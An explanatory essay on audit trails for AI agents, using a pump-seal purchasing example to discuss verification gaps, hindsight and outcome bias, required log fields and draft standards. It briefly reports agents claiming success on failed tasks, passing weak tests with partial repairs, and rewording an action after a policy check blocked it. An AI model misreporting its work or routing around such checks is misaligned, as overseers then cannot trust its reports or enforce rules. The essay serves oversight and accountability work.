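# Audit trails for AI agents: checking work after its consequences are known

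## Why a record helps when work cannot be checked at the time

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision between them. It acts outside its own text through tool calls, which are requests that other software executes, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a payment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted files, messages and payments among the effects that agents already have, so an agent's mistakes can do more than produce faulty text. An agent's transcript is the stored sequence of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its engineering guidance on testing agents. An agent may end its transcript by stating that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether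 the booking database contains a reservation.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of an agent's actions, their context and the stated reasons, kept so that others can examine it later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) also requires the record to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes, and to link technical events to approvals, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log, among other things, the plans that an agent considered and rejected.

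An audit trail involves three roles. The worker is the agent that does the task. The recorder is the system that saves a record of what the worker does, and it does not need to be able to judge the work. The auditor is the person or agent that examines the record afterwards. The worker is often also the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent writes its own log and that, by default, nothing else records each action. In one of its worked cases, the agent's log contains three emails, but a gateway, separate software that the messages pass through, recorded four.

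Suppose a company has an agent buy seals for its pumps. The agent reads the offers and test reports of three suppliers, chooses one, and predicts that 2% of the seals will fail in the first eighteen months. The company installs 400 of them, and after eighteen months 48 have failed instead of the predicted 8. Someone may have forged the supplier's test report. The report may have been genuine, but the agent misread the temperature range in which the seal holds. Or the agent may have read a genuine report correctly, and the supplier broke its promise by changing the material after the order. The number of failures is consistent with all three explanations, but the company would want to respond quite differently to each.

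### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not

A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Jason Wei uses the puzzle as a leading example in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The difference in difficulty between producing work and checking it is called the generation-verification gap. Anyone who can check a grid could in principle find the solution by proposing grids and testing each one, so the gap comes from the effort of searching, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains. The paper adds that when work has no exact test, the checker can only judge its quality approximately. Choosing by that judgement raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a correct result.

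Choosing a seal supplier is nearly the opposite case. There are only three candidates, so if at least one is good, a random guess succeeds at least one time in three. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the general point that producing an answer gets easier as the share of possible answers that are correct rises, and that whether it is then easier than checking depends on the task. Here, judging the choice takes more work than guessing, because a reviewer has to read the same reports, understand the same materials and question the same documents as the agent, which amounts to doing the job again.

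Under one of the three explanations, even the most skilled reviewer could not have found the fault on the day of the order, because the supplier had not yet changed the material. Better reviewers help with the high cost of checking, but not with missing facts, which are a separate obstacle.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying a task as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the expert's accumulated experience, and *t* is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about the result is known. That time is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, around eighteen months for the seals, and years for a venture capital investment. Waiting counts as a cost even if nobody is working in the meantime, because someone remains liable for any undetected error. Experience lowers the cost, since a seasoned buyer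 can sometimes foresee how a purchase will turn out. But experts' wages may rise faster than their experience saves time, and checking then becomes more expensive even though it is quicker. The formula is an assumption of the model, not an estimate from data. Still, it is plausible that, as the formula implies, firms have a private incentive to use agents unchecked where agents are cheap and checking is expensive. Much of this work will therefore realistically be audited later or not checked at all.

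### The dispute over whether checking is easier

Researchers disagree about how many tasks resemble the Sudoku. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. His concern was alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. If people can evaluate this research more easily than they can produce it, he reasoned, they can delegate its production to AI. He noted that most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. He also gave everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers spend far less time judging their staff than the staff spend working.

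Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews of three hours each take twelve. Even so, separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is good evidence that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but weaker evidence that they find the errors, because two committees can overlook the same flaw. Leike also gives nutritional supplements as an example of a consumer product for which evaluation fails. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to learn what is in the bottle, and he notes that the market is full of poor products. Pump seals are closer to supplements than to smartphones in how hard they are for buyers to evaluate.

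In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking work is generally easier than doing it. He argues that people take this intuition from the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition therefore supports the claim only for problems where checking is already easy. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

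Several replies to the post object that the example demands too little of the producer, since a client can require a proof along with the program and send back anything too obscure to follow. Another reply argues that in everyday delegation a client rarely needs to catch every fault, and a fair chance of catching fraud is often enough. Wentworth answers that checking is easy in such cases mostly because clients tolerate missed faults. Reviewers find papers easy to review because nobody expects them to find every problem, and a producer who wants to deceive will exploit whatever they miss.

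One commenter offers a cleaner example than the halting program. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the result will find it very hard to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the producer keeps the two primes and hands them over, the check becomes easy. Notes on how a result came about can likewise make a hard check manageable, though notes on a purchase will never settle the matter as conclusively as the two primes do.

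Measurements on language models do not settle whether checking work is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. Measured against human annotators, the models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. However, a checker that approved every step would score exactly the solving rate, so that rate is easier to beat than it appears. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for checking, but only when the facts appeared in training within a certain range of frequencies. It also cites other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

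Leike and Wentworth disagree less about long-range decisions than their slogans suggest. Leike left open how much easier evaluation is for someone who cannot rely on feedback from the real world, and suggested that rewriting a piece of untrusted code might be easier than finding the flaw hidden in it without running it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports little progress on tasks that are both hard and fuzzy, and grants that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that most household goods have defects the buyer did not know to look for. A reader replied that closer study of popular products had mostly revealed merits, though neither he nor Wentworth had done a count. The case for audit trails requires only that some consequential work is hard to check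 on delivery, which both sides accept.

### The argument for keeping a record

A checker who receives the whole transcript on delivery can still miss important errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and found that people who reviewed a detailed display of its steps missed small errors with large effects. Those people had to establish that nothing was wrong anywhere. An auditor who opens the pump-seal file after eighteen months has a narrower task, because something has gone wrong and the pattern of failures suggests where to look. If the seals failed mainly in the hottest pumps, the auditor would check the temperature range first. People replying to Wentworth made a similar point about code, that confirming a security hole someone has pointed out is usually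 easy, while showing that there are none is extremely hard.

The argument for audit trails can now take the form of five premises.

1. The outcome will later carry information that no checker had when the agent delivered the work. Eighteen months of service test the seals in a way that no reading of documents could. The premise fails if the outcome never becomes visible, or if it is so noisy that a good decision and a bad one would look alike.

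2. Recording an action takes far less skill than judging it. A recorder can store the test report and the order without knowing anything about seals. It is cheap in computing time as well: the system that Nian and colleagues describe added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, and that figure includes a check against rules. What defeats the premise is a record with the wrong contents. If the log shows that the agent placed an order but lacks the report that the agent read, nobody can tell a forgery from a misreading, however many other events the log contains. Reasons are harder to capture than actions, since the recorder can store only the reasons that the agent writes down, and these may not be the ones that produced the choice.

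3. The record survives until the outcome arrives. A company that deletes its logs after twelve months will have nothing to open in month eighteen. Survival also means survival unchanged, and anyone with both a motive and write access can defeat the premise by editing the file.

4. The auditor can link the outcome to the record. This can fail at the search, when nobody finds the relevant entries in a large archive, a practical problem for the log reviews that AI companies carried out in 2026. It can also fail after a successful search. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. The product fails, and a worker who built one component cannot say, even in hindsight, whether that component was at fault, because isolating the faulty part would be a large and expensive project of its own.

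5. Something useful can still be done. The company can replace the remaining seals, claim its money back or change how the agent reads temperature ranges. If a leak has already ruined the machinery and the supplier has gone bankrupt, only the lesson is left, and even the lesson is worth little if the company draws the wrong one or never faces a similar choice again.

If all five premises hold, the record gives the company something it could not have obtained on the day of the order, however much it spent. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about six out of ten. The second and third premises also have a deadline, unlike the others. An auditor can repeat the search or the attribution later with better methods, but as Nian and colleagues stress, no later effort can recreate evidence that nobody captured.

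None of the premises concerns prevention, and a record alone does not prevent failures. The 48 seals fail with or without a log. Preventing the failure requires a check before the tool call takes effect, such as the gate in Nian and colleagues' system, which allows a call, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. The gate stopped every attack in a curated test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But rules of this kind catch forbidden actions, and the gate would very likely have let the seal order through because an authorised agent was making a permitted purchase of an ordinary part from a real supplier.

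A good record does not justify dropping the gate either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reduced supervision moves the work of verification without removing it: someone has to set the agent's authority beforehand, the system has to retain evidence along the way, and someone has to validate the result and repair unintended effects afterwards. It recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. For the pump seals, that might mean placing a small trial order before buying all 400. A trial order would have limited the damage from a forged report or a misread range, but it would not have helped if the supplier changed the material later.

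## What an outcome reveals about an earlier decision

Retrospective verification means judging past work using results that nobody knew at the time. Those results are evidence about the work, but they do not settle whether it was good. A decision is sound if it was reasonable given what the agent knew or could have found out with proportionate effort. Both sound and unsound decisions can turn out well or badly, so how strong a result is as evidence depends on how often each kind of decision leads to it.

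### How far a result shifts the probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that 10% of an agent's decisions are unsound, that 50% of the unsound decisions end badly, and that 5% of the sound ones do too. The figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. Out of 1,000 decisions, the agent would produce the following:

| | Bad result | Good result | Total |
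|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound decision | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound decision | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Of the 95 decisions that end badly, 50 are unsound, so a bad result raises the probability that the decision was unsound from 10% to about 53%. That is a good reason to review the record but a poor reason to blame the agent. The other 50 unsound decisions, half of the total, are among the 905 that end well, so a good result lowers the probability only to about 5.5%.

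A bad result is strong evidence here because it is ten times as common after an unsound decision as after a sound one. In some fields, even sound decisions often end badly. If 25% of them did, as might happen in early-stage investment, a bad result would raise the probability that the decision was unsound to only about 18%.

### What kinds of result come back

A sudden, clear failure is the easiest outcome to trace. If an agent deletes a customer database, staff notice within minutes and know roughly which part of the log to read. Even then, they know only that harm occurred, not whether the agent made a bad decision. It may have followed written instructions that named the wrong database.

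Other failures are visible only as a pattern across many cases. Suppose a company suspects that a new version of its purchasing agent picks a bad supplier in 5% of orders, where the old version did so in 2%. No single bad order can confirm this, because both versions produce some. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

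where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions do not differ, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With rates of 2% and 5%, the answer is roughly 585 orders for each version, in which the company would expect about 12 and 29 failures. At twenty orders a month, each version would need more than two years to supply its share, and by then the company would probably have replaced both.

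People harmed by a decision do not always report it. For example, an agent may wrongly tell customers that they are not entitled to a refund, and most of them will not complain. Suppose the figures above still hold, but the company hears of only one bad result in five, whether or not the decision behind it was sound. A complaint is then as informative as before, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the decision was sound, since it lowers the probability of unsoundness only from 10% to 9.2%.

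Some decisions have no visible result. If the agent wrongly rejects a good supplier, nobody learns how long that supplier's seals would have lasted. In other cases the only visible result is the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks that an agent failed while claiming success, and found that confident wording systematically misled AI judges. Waiting will not show whether such decisions were right, so someone has to check, for instance by looking in the booking database or testing a few seals from the rejected supplier.

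### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Bayes' rule prescribes how much a result should count, but people who know the result tend to make two errors. They overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias), and they rate the decision by its result even when the odds at the time are known and fixed (outcome bias).

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the classic experiments on hindsight. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which ending had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students gave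 an ending a higher probability if they had been told that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%.

The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this remark's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for students who believed the Gurkas had won. An auditor who reads a long log after a failure faces the same risk, because a line that was one of hundreds at the time can later look like an obvious warning.

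Asking people to ignore the outcome helped very little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know. *I knew it all along* describes a later study in which the bias persisted even after Fischhoff had explained it to the participants and told them to avoid it.

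Replications of this design have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual conventions. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Psychologists have also found hindsight bias with other methods, in fields including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so the failed replications cast more doubt on the size of the effect in this task than on the existence of hindsight bias.

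The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and prolong his life but kills 8% of patients. The students' ratings of this decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

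The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the text disclosed. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which 40 people judged choices between cash prizes that depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a gamble 9.9 points higher when it had paid off. They also rated a choice 5 points higher when the rejected option would have paid less.

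Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought the outcome should count. But the 44 who thought it should not also showed the bias, with average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

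It is less clear how knowing the outcome affects an auditor that is an AI system. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave language models 90 short everyday situations and asked how probable certain consequences were. When Jhang disclosed a consequence and instructed the models to set it aside, the estimates of three recent models did not drift towards it and even fell slightly. The instruction mattered for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose estimates were 3.93 points higher without it. These situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and a two-sentence story is a mild test compared with a log of several thousand steps. AI judges can also show a form of outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among known biases, in which an AI judge overlooks errors in the reasoning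 and attends only to whether the final result is correct.

### How a record made beforehand limits both biases

A record made before the outcome guards against errors of memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which people forecast events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their forecasts. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. With the pump seals, the prediction of 2% is in the file, so anyone who later remembers it as 10% can be corrected.

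An early record also keeps knowledge of the outcome from shaping how the case is described. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) studied test cases built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from these summaries than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The paper treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Discharge summaries may also contain more detail, which could explain part of the gap. Hindsight can similarly affect an incident report that an agent or an employee writes after the seals have failed.

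Even with the record, knowing the outcome can still bias the auditor's judgement. Baron and Hershey's participants had every relevant fact and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. Fischhoff's students showed hindsight bias even though they could reread the account as often as they liked.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. If the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad result is a reasonable hint that this hidden information was unfavourable. If the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, the result should not influence the rating. A complete audit trail therefore makes the outcome irrelevant to whether the decision was sound only if the auditor can judge what the trail contains. This was easy in Baron and Hershey's cases, which were a few lines long and gave the exact probabilities. But an auditor who cannot tell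 a careful reading of a materials test from a careless one remains partly ignorant even with a perfect record, so the outcome is still legitimate evidence for that auditor.

A company can learn from the outcome with less bias by splitting the review between two auditors. One sees the record only up to when the order was placed and rates the decision, while the other, who knows about the failures, looks for their cause. It may also help to read the agent's recorded reasons before the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome bias shrank when people first paid attention to the decision maker's intentions.

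*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tried a similar separation within a single AI system. A model could ask a copy of itself that had not seen the information it was supposed to ignore. The models mostly removed the forbidden details from their questions, but often left in pronouns that revealed a person's gender. Audit files can leak information in a similar way. If a company reviews only failures, an auditor who receives a file can infer that the outcome was bad.

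### Reviewing decisions that turned out well

Reviewing only failures spoils the blind test, but the more serious problem is that it misses unsound decisions that happened to succeed. In the table above, a company that reviewed all 95 failures and judged each correctly would find 50 unsound decisions. It would miss the other 50, which are among the 905 successes, and the agent could keep making decisions of the same kind until they led to failures. Baron and Hershey observe that governments seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

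Measurements on AI agents suggest that such hidden cases are common, though their number depends heavily on how they are defined. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, concealed a violation of the procedure the agent was supposed to follow. *AgentLens* (2026) found that "Lucky Passes", correct patches that a programming agent reached through a poor process, made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model. Many of these agents made repeated, incoherent attempts, which wastes effort but may still produce a good patch. Others made partial repairs that passed because the visible tests were too weak to expose what was missing, which is more worrying because these repairs count as successes now but will fail later.

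The remedy is to review a random sample of all decisions as well as the failures. This takes a lot of work, because most of the sampled decisions are sound. With the figures above, an auditor finds about one unsound decision for every two failures reviewed, but only about one for every eighteen successes. A sample of 100 successes would turn up five or six unsound decisions and put the true share somewhere between about 1% and 10%. Reviewing 400 would narrow that range to between 3% and 8%.

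Random reviews are therefore an inefficient way to catch individual mistakes, but they are worth doing because they provide information that reviews of failures alone cannot. Without them, the company does not know how often sound and unsound decisions succeed, so it cannot apply Bayes' rule. It also has no reviewed successes to compare with the failures. Suppose the agent relied on a single test report in 80% of the purchases that failed. If it did the same in 80% of a sample of successful purchases, the figure is no evidence that relying on one report makes failure more likely.

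Once a first random sample has shown where luck plays a large part, a company can spend less on reviews by drawing more of its later samples from those areas. In *AgentLens*, for example, ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of all Lucky Passes. The company still needs to review a few cases everywhere else and correct its estimates for the uneven sampling.

### What the 48 failed seals show

The company expected 8 failures among 400 seals and got 48. If each seal had failed independently with a probability of 2%, there would usually have been between about 5 and 11 failures, and 48 would have been practically impossible. The prediction was wrong for these seals in these pumps, and the true failure rate was probably between 9% and 15%.

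The number is much weaker evidence about the agent. The 400 seals came from one supplier under one order and probably share their material and their installers, so a single cause could have ruined many of them. They are 400 observations of the product but only one of the agent's purchasing decisions. If the earlier figures happened to apply to this agent, one purchase that turned out badly would make it about 53% likely that the decision was unsound.

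The failures also do little to separate the three explanations. Suppose that before the order the company would have put the chance of a misread temperature range at 3%, of a forged test report at 1%, and of a later change in the material at 2%. If each of these would produce about 48 failures, and other causes are negligible, the failures raise all three probabilities by the same factor. Misreading now has a probability of one half, forgery one sixth and a changed material one third, still in the original ratio of 3:1:2. Only evidence that is more likely under some of the explanations than others can change that ratio, such as the report the agent read or a laboratory analysis of a failed seal.

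The failures also don't show that another supplier would have been better. Baron and Hershey could tell their participants what the rejected gamble would have paid, but the company doesn't know how often seals from the two suppliers the agent turned down would have failed. The rate might have been 3% or 20%.

The form of the prediction also limits what an auditor can learn. If the agent had written that it expected 2% of the seals to fail but saw a one-in-twenty chance of a defective delivery, it would have foreseen an outcome like the 48 failures, and the company could have read about that risk before accepting it. From "2%" alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent overlooked this possibility or considered it and left it out.

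## What the record must contain and how long it must be kept

On the day of the order, the company can foresee the kinds of question it will ask eighteen months later, even though it cannot know which explanation it will have to test. It will want to know which action or party caused the failure (attribution), how to restore the earlier state or offset the damage (rollback), and how to choose better next time (learning). The company can work backwards from these questions to list what the recorder has to save.

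The company needs the test report that the agent read. It also needs the order number and return terms to send the remaining seals back, and the two rejected offers to judge whether another supplier was the better choice.

### The fields and their uses

In the table, "yes" means that the task usually fails without the field, and "helps" means that it becomes slower or less certain.

| Field | Attribution | Rollback | Learning | What becomes impossible without it |
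|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments and result of each tool call | yes | yes | yes | Establishing what the agent ordered, paid or changed, and what reply it got |
| Data as the agent read it | yes | no | yes | Telling a misreading from a false source, or from a source that changed later |
| Model and prompt version | yes | no | yes | Linking a fault to an update, or testing the same configuration again |
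| Identity and delegation chain | yes | helps | helps | Tracing an action from the program that executed it back to the person who requested it |
| Approvals | yes | no | helps | Establishing who accepted the risk and what they had seen |
| Retries and blocked attempts | yes | yes | yes | Telling a clean success from a way around a rule, and finding duplicate effects |
| Time of each action | yes | yes | helps | Putting events in order and finding everything that followed the fault |
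| State before the change | helps | yes | helps | Restoring what the agent overwrote or deleted |
| Alternatives considered | helps | no | yes | Comparing the choice with the options the agent turned down |
| Expected result | helps | no | yes | Measuring how wrong the agent's forecast was |

Retries and blocked attempts are easy to overlook because a log of successful actions looks complete without them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the rule. Retries also matter for rollback. If an order request times out and the agent sends it again, the supplier may hold two orders, and cancelling one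 leaves the other in force.

The record should include a field for the agent's name, because a missing identity is hard to recover later. Nian and colleagues report on a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor can estimate which agent wrote which passage. When they removed all agent identifiers, the method attributed between 21% and 24% of passages correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested.

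A developer who designs the log for debugging will probably leave out the alternatives the agent rejected and the result it expected, because neither is useful on the day of the action. Both are worth keeping even if the agent's stated reasons turn out to be unreliable, because the rejected offers are ordinary documents that anyone can compare. If the agent chose partly at random, the log should also include the probability it had of choosing each option, which is needed to compare the options later.

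### Why a re-run cannot replace stored inputs

Running the model again on the same instructions may well produce a different decision. A company that stores only the agent's instructions to save effort therefore can't rely on a second run to settle a dispute.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one of them at random. Setting the software to always take the most probable token removes most, but not all, of this variation. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy. This tiny difference can change which of two almost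 equally probable tokens the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Small chances of divergence accumulate over a long task. If a re-run has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, it has only about a 13% chance of matching throughout a 200-step task. By the time of the dispute, the provider may also have withdrawn the model or changed the hidden instructions sent with each request.

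Even a perfectly repeatable model would need the same inputs to reproduce a decision, and those inputs change over time. The documentation for *auditable*, an open-source tool from the University of Southern California, describes an agent that approves a payment of $2,083.20 because the budget covers it. Six days later, the budget has fallen below that amount. The developers use the example to show how their tool reverses a payment that no longer fits the budget, but it also shows that an auditor who looked only at the current budget would wrongly conclude that the agent had overspent.

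The recorder has to save a copy of the seal supplier's test report, not just a link to it, because the supplier can replace the file behind the link. An auditor can then read what the agent read without running anything. The auditor can also give the model the same documents again, so that any difference in output comes only from the model's own variation.

### The five dimensions of auditability

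Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from the verdict an auditor should be able to deliver. They write it as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that it complied with or violated a stated rule, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the protection of the evidence against changes. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record.

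| Dimension | What the auditor can establish | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions with an entry; average share of the necessary fields in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | The phases around the action, such as approvals and retries | Share of phases in the record; amount of missing content |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rules | Share of rules that the record can settle |
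| Responsibility attribution | Who stood behind the action | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence deserves trust | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures |

The first dimension has two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can include every action but lack the details needed to reconstruct it. Suppose the seal purchase involved ten relevant actions, and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each. A log that contains all ten actions, but only the tool's name and the time for each, scores 10/10 on coverage and 2/5 on fidelity. Lifecycle coverage has a similar pair of measures, because the share of missing phases is a poor guide to how much is missing. A log that captures nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand. An unsolved problem is that, unless the log marks the beginning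 and end of every phase, an auditor cannot distinguish an approval that never took place from one that nobody recorded.

Policy checkability concerns what the paper calls structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". Checking such a rule against the record can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. The paper's main formal result gives a condition for the third outcome. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and *S* the steps whose entries could supply them. If even one field in *F* is absent from the record of every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable. This is because deciding the rule requires every field in *F*, and no combination of entries provides the missing one.

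A company might have twenty rules, five of which depend on who approved an action. If its log format has no field for the approver, no one can tell from the log whether those five rules were followed, however many entries it holds. The format therefore matters more than the volume of the log, and someone has to choose it before the first action.

The result is mathematically modest, as the paper acknowledges, and follows almost directly from the paper's definition of a required field. It also overstates the loss in some individual cases. If a rule demands approval for orders above €10,000, a €2,000 order complies whether or not the log names an approver. Compliance remains undecidable for the larger orders, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

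Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if all the main measures reach thresholds that the operator sets. They give no guidance on choosing those thresholds, and they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their framework also excludes rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

Another limit, which matters more for work that nobody can check on delivery, is that the five dimensions concern compliance and responsibility. The seal purchase may have followed every rule and still been a poor decision. A record could pass on all five dimensions without including the rejected offers or the 2% forecast, and the company could then learn little from it.

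### What the proposed standards cover

The framework in Ojewale covers a model from the choice of training data through deployment and monitoring. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies, employees would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

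This covers the model version and the approvals well. However, Nian and colleagues point out that the list of events includes the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or handovers between agents. In the seals case, such a record would identify the version of the purchasing agent but not the test report the agent read.

An international group of researchers, companies and government bodies drew up recommendations in Singapore in 2026 that come closer to what an auditor of a single decision needs. They cover inputs, rejected plans, tool calls and outcomes, as well as how the agent divided up its goal and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. They make the developer responsible for building the logging, the organisation that uses the agent responsible for configuring and protecting it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates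 several agents responsible for keeping their logs consistent. But the recommendations don't prescribe a format, so two companies could follow them and still produce logs that can't be read with the same tool.

Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, address the record's format. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months and have no official standing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record with eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action and its outcome. The field identifying the language model is optional. For decisions, the record can also include a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered.

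The drawback of this format is that it allows little content. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record for privacy and permits only their hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from a file. A company that wants the originals has to keep them in a separate system. For the seals, the audit record would show that the agent had considered three options and received a document with a certain fingerprint, but not what the options were or what the document said.

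Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, concentrate on who authorised what. They propose four kinds of record:

- interaction records for prompts, approvals and refusals;
- action records for calls to tools and services;
- delegation records for tasks that one agent hands to another;
- authorization transition records for changes in what an agent may do.

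The last kind of record, changes to an agent's permissions, is their most useful addition. An agent that manages a company's stock for weeks may gain and lose permissions, and an auditor has to know which ones it held when it placed an order. If the log includes every change, the auditor can reconstruct the agent's permissions at any point in time. The user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier, so a supplier's record of an order can confirm or contradict the agent's.

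Neither draft has a dedicated field for the expected result or for the state of the data before a change, though the Sharif draft lets implementers add details to an entry. A company that adopted either draft unaltered could trace responsibility more easily than it could undo a change or learn from it. The omission is understandable because both drafts aim at compliance and security, but a company has to add the missing fields itself.

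### How long consequences take and how long logs last

A record has to last until the consequence occurs, someone notices it, and any investigation and dispute are over. For the pump seals, the consequence takes 18 months to occur. If it takes another two months to connect the individual failures and a year to settle the claim against the supplier, the company needs its record for 32 months. Sharif recommends only 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. The draft also counts this period from the end of the agent's session, although the seals only begin to wear when someone installs them.

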